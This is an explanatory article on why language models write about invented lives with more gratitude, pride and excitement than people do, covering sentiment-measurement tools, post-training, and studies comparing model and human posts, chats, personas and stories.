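# Idealised positivity in language model writing: why models use words of gratitude, pride and excitement more than people do

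## How emotional tone is measured and how a writing model is made

Idealised positivity means that a text has more approving and happy emotion words, and fewer negative ones, than comparable human writing. The term concerns large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These models can write a first-person post about an ordinary day without having experienced one. Researchers count words such as "grateful", "proud" and "excited" in these posts, along with words about anger, pain and money trouble, and compare the counts with those in what people write about similar lives.

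Two invented posts about the same day give an idea of the contrast. This one has the tone that many readers now associate with a model:

> What a beautiful day! I started the morning with coffee and a heart full of gratitude, made real progress on a project I'm so proud of, and shared a cosy dinner with my sister. There were a few challenges along the way, but every one of them is a chance to grow. Excited for what tomorrow brings!

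A person might have written it like this:

> Bus 25 min late so I missed the start of the meeting. Nobody noticed, which was depressing too. Fixed the spreadsheet. My sister came over and we had eggs because there was nothing else in. She did her impression of the landlord. Still not happy about the rent. Bed.

Readers can tell human and model writing apart, but measuring how much their tone differs across thousands of posts requires a tool that turns tone into a number. The common tools make different mistakes.

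### Word lists

Most measures of emotional tone use an emotion lexicon, a fixed list that links words to emotions or to positive and negative scores. These scores usually represent valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a word is, regardless of how intense it is.

VADER (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) gives a whole text one score between −1 and +1. Hutto and Gilbert paid ten people to rate each of some 9,000 words, slang terms, acronyms and emoticons from −4 to +4, and kept just over 7,500. "Okay" scores 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. Five rules then adjust the scores in context. Exclamation marks and capital letters strengthen a word, and so does "extremely", while "marginally" weakens it. "But" halves the weight of what precedes it and increases the weight of what follows by half. A negation up to three words before an emotional word reverses its sign, so VADER can score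 "still not happy about the rent" as negative. Hutto and Gilbert treat a text above 0.05 as positive, one below −0.05 as negative, and anything in between as neutral.

VADER works well on tweets. Its scores correlated at 0.881 with the average judgment of 20 people, about as closely as a single human rater's did (0.888). But Hutto and Gilbert tested it on tweets and on sentence-length snippets of reviews and editorials, which are much shorter than a two-hundred-word post. The program's public code adds up the adjusted word scores and divides the sum S by √(S² + 15) to keep the result between −1 and +1. One "good" scores 0.44, and ten score 0.98. A long, mildly cheerful post can therefore score about as high as an ecstatic one. The rule for "but" also causes errors in longer posts. If a researcher scores the whole gratitude post at once, the single "but" near the end halves the weight of "beautiful",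 "gratitude" and "proud", which have nothing to do with it. VADER also gives each word one score, whatever the word means in its sentence. Hutto and Gilbert illustrate this weakness of word lists with "catch", which is negative when it means a hidden problem in a contract and neutral when it means the fish a boat brings in.

For the *NRC Emotion Lexicon* (2011), or EmoLex, Mohammad and Turney asked crowd workers to link English words to eight emotions (anger, fear, anticipation, trust, surprise, sadness, joy and disgust) and to positive or negative sentiment. The lexicon has 14,182 words, each marked 0 or 1 for every category (Mohammad, *Sentiment And Emotion Lexicons*). A word can be linked to an emotion it only brings to mind. *Practical and Ethical Considerations in the Effective use of Emotion and Sentiment Lexicons* (Mohammad, 2020) gives the example of "party", which is associated with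 joy but doesn't mean joy. A sentence about a cancelled party therefore still counts as joyful. *Crowdsourcing a Word-Emotion Association Lexicon* (2013), a fuller account of how the lexicon was made, reports that the workers agreed less about positive words than about negative ones, with a Fleiss's kappa (agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1) of 0.45 for positive words and 0.62 for negative words. Studies of a surplus of happy words depend more on the positive labels, which are the less reliable ones.

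EmoLex has no rules for context, so the "happy" in "still not happy about the rent" counts as a happy word. In a note on the EmoLex web page, Mohammad marks the list's tenth anniversary and praises its users for "not shying away even from sadness, fear, and anger". A count would record all three emotions, although he is plainly celebrating.

*Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) compares posts by people with disabilities with posts that models wrote in the role of such people. For each post, it divides the number of joy words by the number of words that EmoLex links to any emotion, then averages the results over all posts. If a post has four emotion words and one of them is a joy word, its joy share is 25%, however long the post is. The figure describes the mixture of emotions but not how frequent emotion words are. Because one word can belong to several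 emotions, the shares in a post can add up to more than 100%.

Another list that turns up often is labMT, a set of happiness scores. Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues (2012), in *Positivity of the English language*, merged the 5,000 most frequent words from each of four sources (Twitter, Google Books, the *New York Times* and song lyrics) into a list of 10,222, and collected 50 ratings of each word on a scale from 1 to 9. "Laughter" averages 8.50, "terrorist" 1.30 and "the" 4.98. A text's score is the average over its words. The raters saw each word in isolation, so "happy" counts the same in "not happy" as in "so happy". Ratings varied widely for profanities and for words about alcohol, religion and capitalism, which the averages don't show. A majority of common English words score above the midpoint of 5, so a text that averages above 5 isn't necessarily cheerful.

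LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) is a proprietary program that psychologists have used since the 1990s. It reports the percentage of a text's words that belong to categories such as positive emotion and negative emotion. In the version that Hutto and Gilbert examined, the positive list had 406 words and the negative list had 499. Every word on a list counted the same, so calling the food "exceptional" scored no higher than calling it "okay". That version also left out slang and emoticons, which makes people's informal writing look less emotional than it is.

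All of these lists would probably miss the warmest moment in the bus post, the sister's impression of the landlord, because that sentence contains no emotion words. People convey a good deal of feeling this way when they write. Mohammad therefore asks researchers to make claims only about word use. They may report that anger words rose by 20%, but not that anger did. He also advises them to compare one body of text with another rather than interpret a single figure, to check the most frequent matched words by hand, and to draw no conclusions about individual sentences. This advice suits language models well, because researchers can count uses of "grateful" without deciding whether a model can feel gratitude.

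### Classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples instead of looking words up. The usual source of examples is *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), a collection of 58,000 Reddit comments. Three to five people read each comment and chose among 27 emotions and "neutral". The collection suits the present question because gratitude, pride and excitement each have their own label, as do admiration, approval, joy, optimism and relief. EmoLex would put most of these under joy or trust. Demszky and colleagues then trained BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers use mainly for classifying text, to give each comment a probability for every label.

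The classifier is much more accurate for gratitude than for pride or excitement. Human raters had also tagged 79% of the comments it tagged as gratitude (its precision), and it found 95% of all the comments they had tagged that way (its recall). For pride, the precision was 67% and the recall 25%, so it missed three in four proud comments. It tended to label them as admiration, a more common emotion. For excitement, the precision was 26%, so the raters disagreed with about three in four of its tags. F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86 for gratitude, 0.36 for pride and 0.34 for excitement, with an average of 0.46 over all 28 labels. Later classifiers are only somewhat better. The models in *Emo Pillars* (2025) average about 0.55 on the same comments.

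The labels are part of the problem. The comments are 3 to 30 tokens long (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark), and the raters saw them without the thread they came from. Three or more raters agreed on a label in only 31% of cases. *Emo Pillars* lists low agreement and very uneven label frequencies among the collection's drawbacks, and cites work showing that more labels fit a comment when its context is missing.

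Even the high figure for gratitude, 0.86, may not apply to a phrase like "a heart full of gratitude" at breakfast. That phrase is addressed to nobody, whereas the words most typical of gratitude in GoEmotions are "thanks" and "thank", which commenters use as ordinary courtesies when answering one another.

Emotion classifiers also miss a writer's attitude. In *Beyond the “Feeling” of AI*, Mansfield, Laudenbach and Brown (2026) ran a GoEmotions classifier on a scholar's heavily qualified sentence about freezing and thawing in the chaparral, which used words such as "at least" and "usually". The classifier rated the sentence 97% neutral, a score that an indifferent writer's sentence could also get.

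### The distinctive-word score

Unlike lexicons and classifiers, which measure emotions that somebody chose in advance, the distinctive-word score compares every word in two collections of texts and measures how reliably it is more frequent in one than in the other. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) introduced the score for political texts, and its example shows why simpler measures fail.

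They compared what Democratic and Republican senators said about abortion in 1999 and 2000. When they subtracted one party's rate of use from the other's, words like "to" and "the" ranked highest, because very common words produce large differences by chance. When they took the ratio of the odds instead, rare words ranked too high, because rare words produce extreme ratios by chance, and a word that only one party used has an infinite ratio. Republicans' odds of using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times the Democrats', which is informative, but their odds of using "April" were 7.4 times the Democrats'.

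Monroe and colleagues address this by dividing the gap by its uncertainty. A word occurs y₁ times in the first collection, which is n₁ words long, and y₂ times in the second, which is n₂ words long. To remove the infinities, the researcher adds a small "prior count", a, to each side, as if the word had already turned up that often.

```
difference in log-odds:  d = ln((y₁ + a) / (n₁ − y₁)) − ln((y₂ + a) / (n₂ − y₂))
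standard error:          s ≈ √( 1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a) )
distinctive-word score:  z = d / s
```

(The full formula adds the prior counts of all the other words to the two denominators. With a prior as small as the one below, this changes nothing visible.)

In an invented example, "grateful" occurs 120 times in 250,000 words by models and 15 times in 260,000 words by people, and the prior count is 1. The log-odds are ln(121/249,880) = −7.633 for the models and ln(16/259,985) = −9.696 for the people, a difference of about 2.06. The standard error is √(1/121 + 1/16), or about 0.27, and nearly all of it comes from the smaller human count. Dividing the difference by the standard error gives a z of about 7.8. Many researchers treat a z beyond 1.96 in either direction as a real difference, because chance alone would produce a score that far from zero only one time in twenty.

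The z measures how reliable the gap is, and d measures its size. Here d is 2.06, and e raised to the power 2.06 is about 8, so the odds of meeting "grateful" are about eight times higher in the models' text. Two more invented examples show how much a gap's size and its reliability can differ.

| Word | Uses in 250,000 words by models | Uses in 260,000 words by people | d | Odds ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
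| grateful | 120 | 15 | 2.06 | 7.9 | 7.8 |
| good | 1,500 | 1,000 | 0.45 | 1.6 | 10.9 |
| thrilled | 6 | 0 | 1.99 | 7.3 | 1.9 |

"Good" has the highest z even though its gap is by far the smallest, because the word is common. "Thrilled" has nearly the same estimated gap as "grateful", but its z falls short of 1.96 because it was used only six times. Collecting more text also raises z. If both collections were twice as long and every word were used at the same rate, "grateful" would score about 11. Comparing z scores across studies therefore makes little sense, as does treating a ranking by z as a ranking by the size of the gap.

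The score has weaknesses. Even if two sets of texts had no real differences in how often they used 5,000 words, about 250 of those words would still pass the 1.96 cutoff. This is one reason to prefer a stricter cutoff, and Demszky and colleagues, who use the same method to find the words typical of each emotion, use 3. The standard error also treats every word as an independent draw. But a person who writes "grateful" once is likely to write it again, and ten answers from one model to one prompt resemble each other, so the formula underestimates the uncertainty. Researchers studying tone often combine the score with a lexicon. Bombieri and colleagues keep the words that pass 1.96 and then discard those without an emotion in EmoLex. The resulting list leaves out every difference that doesn't involve an emotion word, and it repeats EmoLex's mistakes about which words are emotional.

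### From base model to assistant

If the counts show a surplus, its source depends on how developers make a model that answers requests.

Developers begin with an enormous amount of text from web pages, books, forum threads and computer code. The training program shows the model a passage, and the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After a vast number of these steps, the developers have a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. A base model continues whatever text it is given. After "Bus 25 min late so", it will probably continue as people who write such sentences do, and after the first line of a press release, it will continue the press release. It may follow a question with an answer, or with more questions, as on a worksheet.

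Post-training is everything developers do to the model afterwards. They usually start by fine-tuning it on example answers. People, or now often other models, write good replies to a large number of requests. The model learns to predict those replies the same way it learned to predict web pages, and it picks up their manner along with their content. If the examples are always upbeat, the model learns to predict upbeat replies.

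The next stage is preference tuning, which trains the model towards answers that raters, or a model of raters, prefer. The model writes two or more answers to the same request and a rater picks the best one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores how good an answer is, and then adjust the writing model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. (Some methods skip the reward model and train the writing model directly on the pairs of answers.) A rater choosing between the gratitude post and the bus post as replies to "write a post about your day" might pick the gratitude post because it is better organised, kinder or longer. The data record her choice but usually not her reason. A slight preference for sunny answers, repeated over many thousands of comparisons, could lead the reward model to give higher scores for sunniness itself. Developers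 now add further stages, such as practice on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, but their bearing on tone is less obvious.

A surplus of happy words could come from the original human text, the example answers or the raters' choices. The most direct way to separate these sources is to compare a base model with the assistant its developers made from it, though outsiders can do this only if the company has released both.

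What a model is asked to write also affects its tone. Studies of first-person writing mostly rely on a persona prompt, an instruction to write as a described person. Bombieri and colleagues begin theirs with "Imagine you are", followed by a person with a disability, autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy or depression, or simply "a person". The prompt then asks for a social media post in which this person introduces themselves and does one other thing, such as telling what they felt or did that day, commenting on events, or asking the community for advice. The model has to invent the day and the feelings, and guess what kind of post the researcher wants. People introducing themselves to strangers are prone to social desirability, the tendency to present oneself in ways others approve of. Bombieri and colleagues deliberately kept the prompts bare because more detail could push the model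 towards particular topics and introduce the stereotypes they wanted to look for. The prompts therefore don't mention things like rent, a late bus or a bad week, so any such details have to come from the model.

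## The study that found "grateful", "excited" and "proud" among the models' most distinctive words

Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher presented a short paper, *Do LLMs Authentically Represent Affective Experiences of People with Disabilities*, at a conference in Cagliari in September 2025. It compares Reddit posts by disabled people with posts that three language models wrote in the role of disabled people. Their longer journal article, *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, published in April 2026, uses the same posts and gives the same figures for sentiment and depression. It adds the distinctive-word scores and another 1,080 model posts in which the writer is simply "a person".

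### How the researchers collected the posts

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B Instruct. They were released between December 2023 and July 2024, several generations before the models in use at the end of 2026. Both papers describe studying "the base model", but all three models had been post-trained. Bombieri and colleagues ran a compressed version of Mixtral because their hardware was limited, and used the other two through the companies' paid services. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to 1.0 so that one prompt would produce varied posts.

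The researchers combined each of the six disabled personas with each of six activities to make 36 prompts. Each model answered each prompt ten times, giving 360 posts per model and 1,080 in total. For the generic persona, the researchers kept five of the activities and changed the sixth from sharing experiences related to the disability to sharing "the experiences related to your status". Each model answered each of these six prompts 60 times, giving another 1,080 posts in total.

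The human posts came from six Reddit forums: r/disability, r/blind, r/autism, r/depression, r/deaf and r/cerebralpalsy. Relatives, doctors and scientists also write there, so the researchers first used Mixtral to select posts whose authors wrote in the first person and explicitly mentioned a disability or illness of their own. They then drew 450 of these posts at random from r/disability and 220 from each of the other forums. Three annotators independently labelled the same 50 posts and agreed very closely, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.875. They then read all 1,550 posts and removed Mixtral's mistakes, about a fifth of the total. Both papers give the final number as 1,250, although the counts for the six forums add up to 1,249.

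The manual check matters because Mixtral was right only 78% of the time and was helping to choose the human posts that its own posts would be compared with. But the annotators saw only the posts Mixtral had selected. A blind person's post about a broken boiler would be missing if it didn't mention blindness. The researchers also had to take the writers at their word, and they acknowledge in the conference paper that some may be bots or people pretending to be disabled.

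In other respects the two collections match fairly well. The Reddit posts average 208 tokens and the models' posts in the role of disabled people average 238, and each collection has roughly 260,000 tokens. Posts from r/depression make up 16% of the human collection, and depression is one of the six personas, so the human posts don't look gloomier merely because the study sampled more depressed writers. The posts differ more in purpose, since the models were introducing themselves and many Reddit users wanted advice.

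### Sentiment and signs of depression

VADER rated 99.72% of GPT-4o-mini's posts as positive, which is all but one of the 360. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest share of the three models, at 96.39%. VADER rated 53.06% of the Reddit posts by disabled people as negative, nearly 47% as positive and only two posts as neutral.

The positivity is most telling in the depressed personas, for which each model wrote 60 posts. GPT-4o-mini produced only one negative post across all its personas, so at least 59 of its 60 posts as a person with depression were positive.

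A post can score as positive without being cheerful throughout. In one of Mixtral's depression posts, the writer has days when it is hard to get out of bed and is sometimes "knocked down by a wave of sadness". The same post goes on to mention self-care, resilience, support and a "meaningful and fulfilling" life, and that many pleasant words can easily raise a text's score above zero. VADER also gives long texts more extreme scores, which probably explains why so few posts were neutral. The percentages show how many posts scored above or below zero, but not by how much.

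To look for signs of depression, the researchers used a classifier that sorts posts into "not depressed", "moderately depressed" and "severely depressed". Poświata and Perełkiewicz (2022) describe it in *OPI@LT-EDI-ACL2022*; they built it for a competition among 31 teams, which they won. It labelled 20.42% of the Reddit posts severe and 26.26% moderate. It labelled none of the models' posts severe, but found moderate signs in 15 of Gemini's posts (4.17%), one of Mixtral's and none of GPT-4o-mini's. According to Bombieri and colleagues, these cases all came from prompts that asked for a person with depression. Gemini's 15 posts were a quarter of those it wrote from such prompts.

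The classifier is not very accurate. Poświata and Perełkiewicz report that it labelled 65.8% of the competition's test posts correctly, with an average F1 of 0.583. On a separate set, its most common error was labelling moderate cases as severe, so the division of the Reddit posts into 20% and 26% is unreliable. Its training data also came from Reddit, and more than 60% of those posts had a depression label, which may have made it prone to labelling Reddit prose as depressed. Neither paper by Bombieri and colleagues reports checking the classifier's labels on text written by models, which was not in its training data.

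Still, if the collections were similar, ordinary errors would be unlikely to produce a gap as large as 47% versus 4% or less. The posts from r/depression don't fully explain the human figure either. Even if the classifier flagged all 204 of them, it must also have flagged more than a third of the posts from the other five forums.

### The distinctive words

The journal article then identifies the words that distinguish the two collections. Monroe and colleagues' distinctive-word score and the EmoLex filter leave about 175 words on the models' side. "Excited" ranks seventh, "grateful" eighth and "proud" thirteenth. The table shows a selection from both sides.

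| Typical of the models | Score | Typical of Reddit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| love | 10.51 | job | 10.22 |
| excited | 9.64 | pain | 9.11 |
| grateful | 9.34 | worse | 7.13 |
| joy | 8.78 | bad | 7.10 |
| proud | 8.21 | doctor | 6.92 |
| passionate | 7.24 | hate | 6.28 |
| frustration | 5.94 | money | 6.04 |
| overwhelming | 5.46 | tired | 5.78 |
| gratitude | 4.69 | depressed | 5.47 |
| sadness | 2.14 | suicidal | 3.52 |

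Bombieri and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort each list into themes and corrected the result by hand. The Reddit themes include the medical system, work, money and law, and self-harm and suicide. The models' list has none of these, but includes "Motivation and Inspiration" and "Community and Belonging". The sorting is rough ("august" and "wear" are under work), but the words themselves show much the same difference. Reddit users write "afford", "income", "debt" and "homeless". Their full list, before the EmoLex filter, adds "insurance", "rent", "bills" and the abbreviations of two American disability benefits, SSDI and SSI. The three models seldom mentioned SSDI in their posts about life with a disability, although a model with information about it could easily have done so.

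Bombieri and colleagues added up the emotions that EmoLex links to the words in each list. Positive emotions made up 81.09% of the total for the models and 31.18% for Reddit. The positive category included trust, surprise and anticipation as well as joy, which is generous because people also anticipate bad news.

The wording of the prompts explains some of the scores. The models' two highest-scoring words, "share" (19.06) and "community" (17.06), echo prompts that asked for posts "sharing" something or "asking the community" a question. "Today" (14.70, in the unfiltered list) appears in four of the six activities. No prompt contains "grateful", "excited", "proud" or "joy", so the models supplied those words. Repetition also raises scores. "Alex" scores 14.24 because the models repeatedly gave that name to people they invented, and the formula counts each use as independent evidence.

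The human results contain a mistake too. The word lists have no apostrophes, as entries such as "dont" and "cant" show, so "I'll" must have become "ill". Bombieri and colleagues cite "ill" (6.18) as a sign of how much disabled people write about their health, but an unknown part of that score probably comes from "I'll". Some of the score for "hell" (4.06) may come from "he'll". "Pain", "doctor", "surgery" and "hospital" don't have this problem, so they still support the medical theme.

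The EmoLex filter makes the published tables odder than the full lists. It kept "toast", "garden" and "mountain" as emotion words on the models' side but removed "amazing" (9.60), "incredible" (7.22) and "thrilled" (5.25). On the Reddit side it removed "scared" (5.49) and "sad" (2.35). The full lists therefore support the contrast at least as well as the filtered ones. Surprisingly, neither full list contains "happy", the plainest word for feeling good. The models' surplus in this comparison is in more specific words, such as "grateful" and "excited". Part of the reason could be that people also write "not happy", which the count treats as a use of "happy".

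The article doesn't say how often each word occurred, so readers can't work out from the scores whether the models used "grateful" three times as often as people or thirty times. They could calculate the ratio from the posts, which the researchers have released.

### Unhappy feelings on the models' list

The models' list also includes words for unpleasant feelings, such as "frustration", "overwhelming" and "sadness", as well as "overwhelmed" (2.85), "depression" (2.76), "exhaustion" (2.04) and "apathy" (1.97). The unfiltered list has "felt" (8.19) and "emotions" (6.26). This suggests that the models name both pleasant and unpleasant feelings more than people do.

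The prompts account for some of this, since one in six was a request for "the emotions you felt today". The personas matter too. In a Gemini post by an autistic persona, loud noises are "overwhelming", and a post by a depressed persona is almost certain to include the word "depression".

Reddit users also name plenty of feelings, but they tend to use different words for them. The models' distinctive words include "sadness", "depression" and "exhaustion", while those of Reddit users include "sad", "depressed" and "tired". Similarly, "feeling" (7.99) is typical of the models and "feel" (2.50) of people. There are exceptions, such as "anxiety" (4.81), which is more typical of Reddit. But on the whole, the models write about an emotion as something a person has or goes through, while people write that they are tired, hate something or were crying.

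Words for anger show the clearest difference. "Angry" (3.41), "mad" (2.64) and "hate" (6.28) are all typical of Reddit, along with a good deal of swearing, while the closest word on the models' list is "frustration". The models do mention difficulty, and "challenges" has one of their highest scores in the unfiltered list (14.06), but they mostly leave out fear, rage, and the particular things that people are afraid of or angry about.

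The sample posts show this better than the scores. A Reddit user who was born blind recalls hating every blind schoolmate and now thinks it was really self-hatred. GPT-4o-mini's blind persona is "a proud member of the blind community" whose journey "has had its challenges" but has also brought incredible experiences. Both posts describe being blind or visually impaired since birth and mention that it was hard, but only the Reddit user gives any idea of what was hard about it. Bombieri and colleagues describe the models' usual storyline as a move from challenge through growth to acceptance.

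### Disabled personas and "a person"

The posts by "a person" help show whether the models treated disability as a special case. If they did, the surplus of happy words should shrink when the prompt doesn't mention disability.

Bombieri and colleagues also compared the posts models wrote as a generic persona with those they wrote as disabled personas. "Passionate" (8.07), "gratitude" (7.45) and "excited" (7.19) were typical of the generic persona, while "proud" (5.94) was typical of the disabled ones, along with "struggle", "strength" and "victory". "Grateful", "joy" and "love" are on neither list, even before the EmoLex filter, so the models used them at about the same rate whether or not the persona was disabled. Pride seems to be associated with disability in these posts, while gratitude and excitement appear with both kinds of persona.

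The researchers didn't collect Reddit posts by people without disabilities for this comparison, because such people rarely say that they aren't disabled and are therefore hard to find. The results show that the habit isn't confined to disability, but they can't show that "a person" in a model's post is more grateful than an ordinary person on Reddit.

"Related" (6.14) and "status" (5.70) are typical of the generic posts, evidently because one of the prompts contained the phrase "related to your status". The unfiltered list also has "eg" (8.29), "insert" (8.20) and the run-together "hobbiesinterests", which look like the remains of blanks for a user to fill in. If so, the models sometimes treated the task as drafting a template for somebody else rather than imagining a person's day. The days they did imagine tended to involve hiking, photography and sourdough.

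VADER scores barely differ between the disabled personas' posts and the generic persona's, because nearly all the posts in both sets are positive. But in all three models, the disabled personas' posts had a smaller share of joy and anticipation words and a larger share of sadness words. They also had a larger share of anger words in GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, and of fear words in GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral. Among the words typical of the disabled personas, 39.05% of the linked emotions were negative, against 20.76% for the generic persona. The disabled personas' posts were much more positive than disabled people's posts on Reddit, but slightly less positive than the generic persona's.

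The models also wrote about different subjects for the two kinds of persona. "Inclusive", "accessible" and "advocate" are typical of the disabled personas, and "career", "profession", "festival" and "sunset" of the generic one. Bombieri and colleagues object that this reduces disabled people to their disability and leaves out their work and leisure. The Reddit posts support their point about work. "Job" has the highest score of any emotion-linked word on the human side, and even "career" (2.40) is more typical of Reddit than of the models' disabled personas. Disabled people write a lot about work, often because they can't get it or keep it, while the models mostly wrote about it for personas without a stated disability. The researchers connect the emphasis on strength and victory with what critics call "inspiration porn", the portrayal of disabled people mainly as a source of inspiration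 for others.

### What the researchers think the cause is

In the journal article's conclusion, Bombieri and colleagues suggest that the idealised tone "likely stems from" training on human feedback, safeguards and other methods for preventing offensive or harmful output. If these methods treat negative or ambivalent text as undesirable, a model may learn to "err on the side of positivity". They suggest that the slightly darker tone of the disabled personas comes instead from web text that associates disability with negative emotions. They also mention that the models may be following socially desirable narratives.

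The study doesn't test these suggestions, because the researchers had no posts from the same models from before preference tuning. They also point out that their results hold only for the model versions they tested, and that no disabled people judged the models' posts.

The generic persona counts against one possible explanation, overcorrection, in which a model avoids negative stereotypes so strongly that the portrait becomes unrealistically favourable. Overcorrection could explain why a blind persona is so proud, but it can't easily explain why "a person", about whom there is no stereotype to avoid, is even more excited and writes even more about gratitude.

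## The case that the surplus is a general habit of models

The generic persona in Bombieri and colleagues' study suggests that the happy tone doesn't depend on disability. It might still depend on the task, because all their prompts asked for self-introductions, which encourage writers to present themselves favourably. If the tone is a general habit, it should also appear in other kinds of writing, in models from several companies, and with measures other than VADER. On the whole it does, but the gap between models and people is much larger in some cases than in others.

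### Simulated conversations

Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, set up chatrooms in which a model played every participant. They tested eight models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-3.5, three versions of Meta's Llama (3.1, 3.3 and 4), and two DeepSeek models. Most rooms had between two and eight participants. Each participant had a role written by either the model or a crowd worker, and contributed two or three sentences at a time on a topic such as whether government surveillance is necessary. This produced 4,400 conversations.

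Bian and colleagues compared the models' turns with those in two existing collections of chats between pairs of crowd workers. In PersonaChat the workers played assigned characters, and in TopicalChat they discussed things they had just read, such as newspaper articles. VADER scored the models' turns as more positive than people's in every comparison except the one between o3 and TopicalChat, where the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.971). o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, reasoning models that work through a problem in writing before they answer, were both less positive than the other six models.

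PersonaChat's crowd workers were also pretending to be somebody else, so the gap can't arise simply because people have real troubles to write about and models don't. But with 178,824 turns by models and 319,816 by people, even a tiny difference would be statistically significant, so the p-values are little guide to the size of the gap. VADER also gives longer texts more extreme scores, and the crowd workers' turns were probably shorter than the models'.

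Bian and colleagues then ran LIWC on the same turns and found that the models used fewer words of negation and disagreement than people did. People also used more emotion words yet got lower scores, so their emotions must be more mixed, and at least part of the gap comes from what the models left out. The tone also became more positive as rooms grew beyond five participants, though only Llama 3.1 took part in the largest rooms, which had up to 32. Bian and colleagues suggest that the simulated participants amplify one another's optimism.

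In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026), AI agents took turns commenting on Reddit threads about entertainment, gaming, technology and relationships. Their comments were more positive and much less toxic than those of the Reddit users. The agents whose personas were drawn from real users wrote more like people and had more varied ideas, but they too were more positive than people.

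### Invented people and their opinions

Researchers sometimes use models to invent large numbers of people who answer surveys in place of real respondents. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated about a million of these personas with six open models, including Llama 3.1 and Mixtral. They began with an age, sex, race and US state drawn from census data, then gave the model more freedom at each of three further levels. At the first, it chose an income, education and occupation from fixed categories. At the second, it added details such as political views and leisure activities in its own words. At the third, it wrote a free-form description of the person.

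As the models supplied more of the detail, the personas scored as more positive on TextBlob, a program that rates words much as VADER does. In a word cloud of the free descriptions for Florida, "love" and "proud" are prominent, along with "family", "community" and "heritage". Li and colleagues found no comparable words for hardship.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. A list that gives only a person's age, sex, race and state has hardly any emotional words to score, so the score was likely to rise once a model began writing prose. Li and colleagues had no descriptions written by people for comparison, and a word cloud can't show whether a word is unusually common. Their prompt also told the models to elaborate on every demographic fact, including race, so some of the pride is probably pride in heritage.

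The lives models invent are idealised in other ways too. In the roles that the models in Bian and colleagues' study wrote for the chatrooms, between 26.6% and 62.2% of people had professional jobs, depending on the model, compared with 10.4% of the world's workforce. Farm workers and people in elementary occupations such as cleaning make up 40.2% of the workforce, but no more than 6.4% of any model's roles.

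*Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (Prama, Danforth and Dodds, 2025) compares models' answers with people's. The study covers Bangladesh, which the researchers call low-resource because AI developers have relatively little data in its language. A sociologist wrote 100 questions about politics, religion and gender. Seven models, including GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and Llama 3.3, answered them in the roles of men, women, supporters of the two main parties, and members of four religions. Bangladeshis from these groups answered the same questions. The numbers of questions and personas imply 260 human answers and 1,820 from the models.

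On labMT's scale from 1 to 9, the models' answers averaged 5.99 and the people's 5.60. The models used words like "freedom", "harmony", "rights" and "support" more often than people did, and "violence", "corruption", "attacks" and "failure" less often. Prama and colleagues left out words that score between 4 and 6, which makes the gap wider than it would be over the whole text. They don't give separate averages for the seven models, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-5 was as positive as the older ones.

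In one example, the question was whether Sheikh Mujibur Rahman is the undisputed father of the nation. A supporter of his party's rival accused the other side of "a deliberate distortion of history". GPT-5, playing a supporter of the rival party, called him an important figure and described the war of independence as a collective effort by millions of Bengalis. The model kept the party's position but left out the accusation. Some of the words counted as happy are misleading, though. For example, "liberation" raises the score even when it is part of the name of the Liberation War.

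Life stories are closer to the personal posts that Bombieri and colleagues studied, and the results for them are mixed. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) asked three models to tell an African American person's life story as if in an interview, and to write tweets in African-American English. They compared the results with 272 real interviews and about 110,000 real tweets. VADER's average score per sentence was 0.135 for people, 0.146 for Google's Gemma 2, 0.160 for Llama 3 and 0.260 for GPT-4o-mini. Scoring single sentences avoids VADER's problem with long texts, and on this measure two of the three models scored only slightly higher than people.

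GPT-4o-mini also wrote only one negative post in Bombieri and colleagues' study, so it was the most positive model in two quite different tasks. Dunlap and McCoy read a sample of the other two models' interviews and found many stereotypes, such as absent fathers, drug dealers and sirens at night. A model can evidently write about hardship when it associates hardship with the persona, but the resulting drop in its positive score hardly means that the story is more realistic.

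### Stories and wordplay

A model can also be positive in its choice of plot, whatever words it uses. Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, collected 819 plot summaries of recent, mostly little-known films from Wikipedia. They gave GPT-4 the genre, a reworded title and the opening situation of each film, and asked it to write its own summary. They used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

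Sixteen annotators with training in English or story analysis then classified 440 of the summaries by how the main character's fortunes change, with three annotators per summary.

| Course of the story | Human summaries | GPT-4 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Fall, rise, then fall | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Steady rise | 4.4% | 13.0% |

In GPT-4's most common plot, which made up more than half of its summaries, a character gets into trouble and out again. This was also the most common plot in the human summaries, but GPT-4 used it more. The exact percentages are uncertain because the sample is small (1.3% of about 220 summaries is three), but the two falling plots together made up 23.9% of the human summaries and 3.0% of GPT-4's, a gap too large to be an accident of sampling. The genres were the same in both sets, so the difference can't come from people writing more horror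 films.

Tian and colleagues also measured the main character's feelings sentence by sentence. GPT-4's characters felt better than the human writers' characters, especially in the second half of the story. This result is less convincing than the one about plot types, because GPT-4 itself chose the adjectives that described the characters' feelings.

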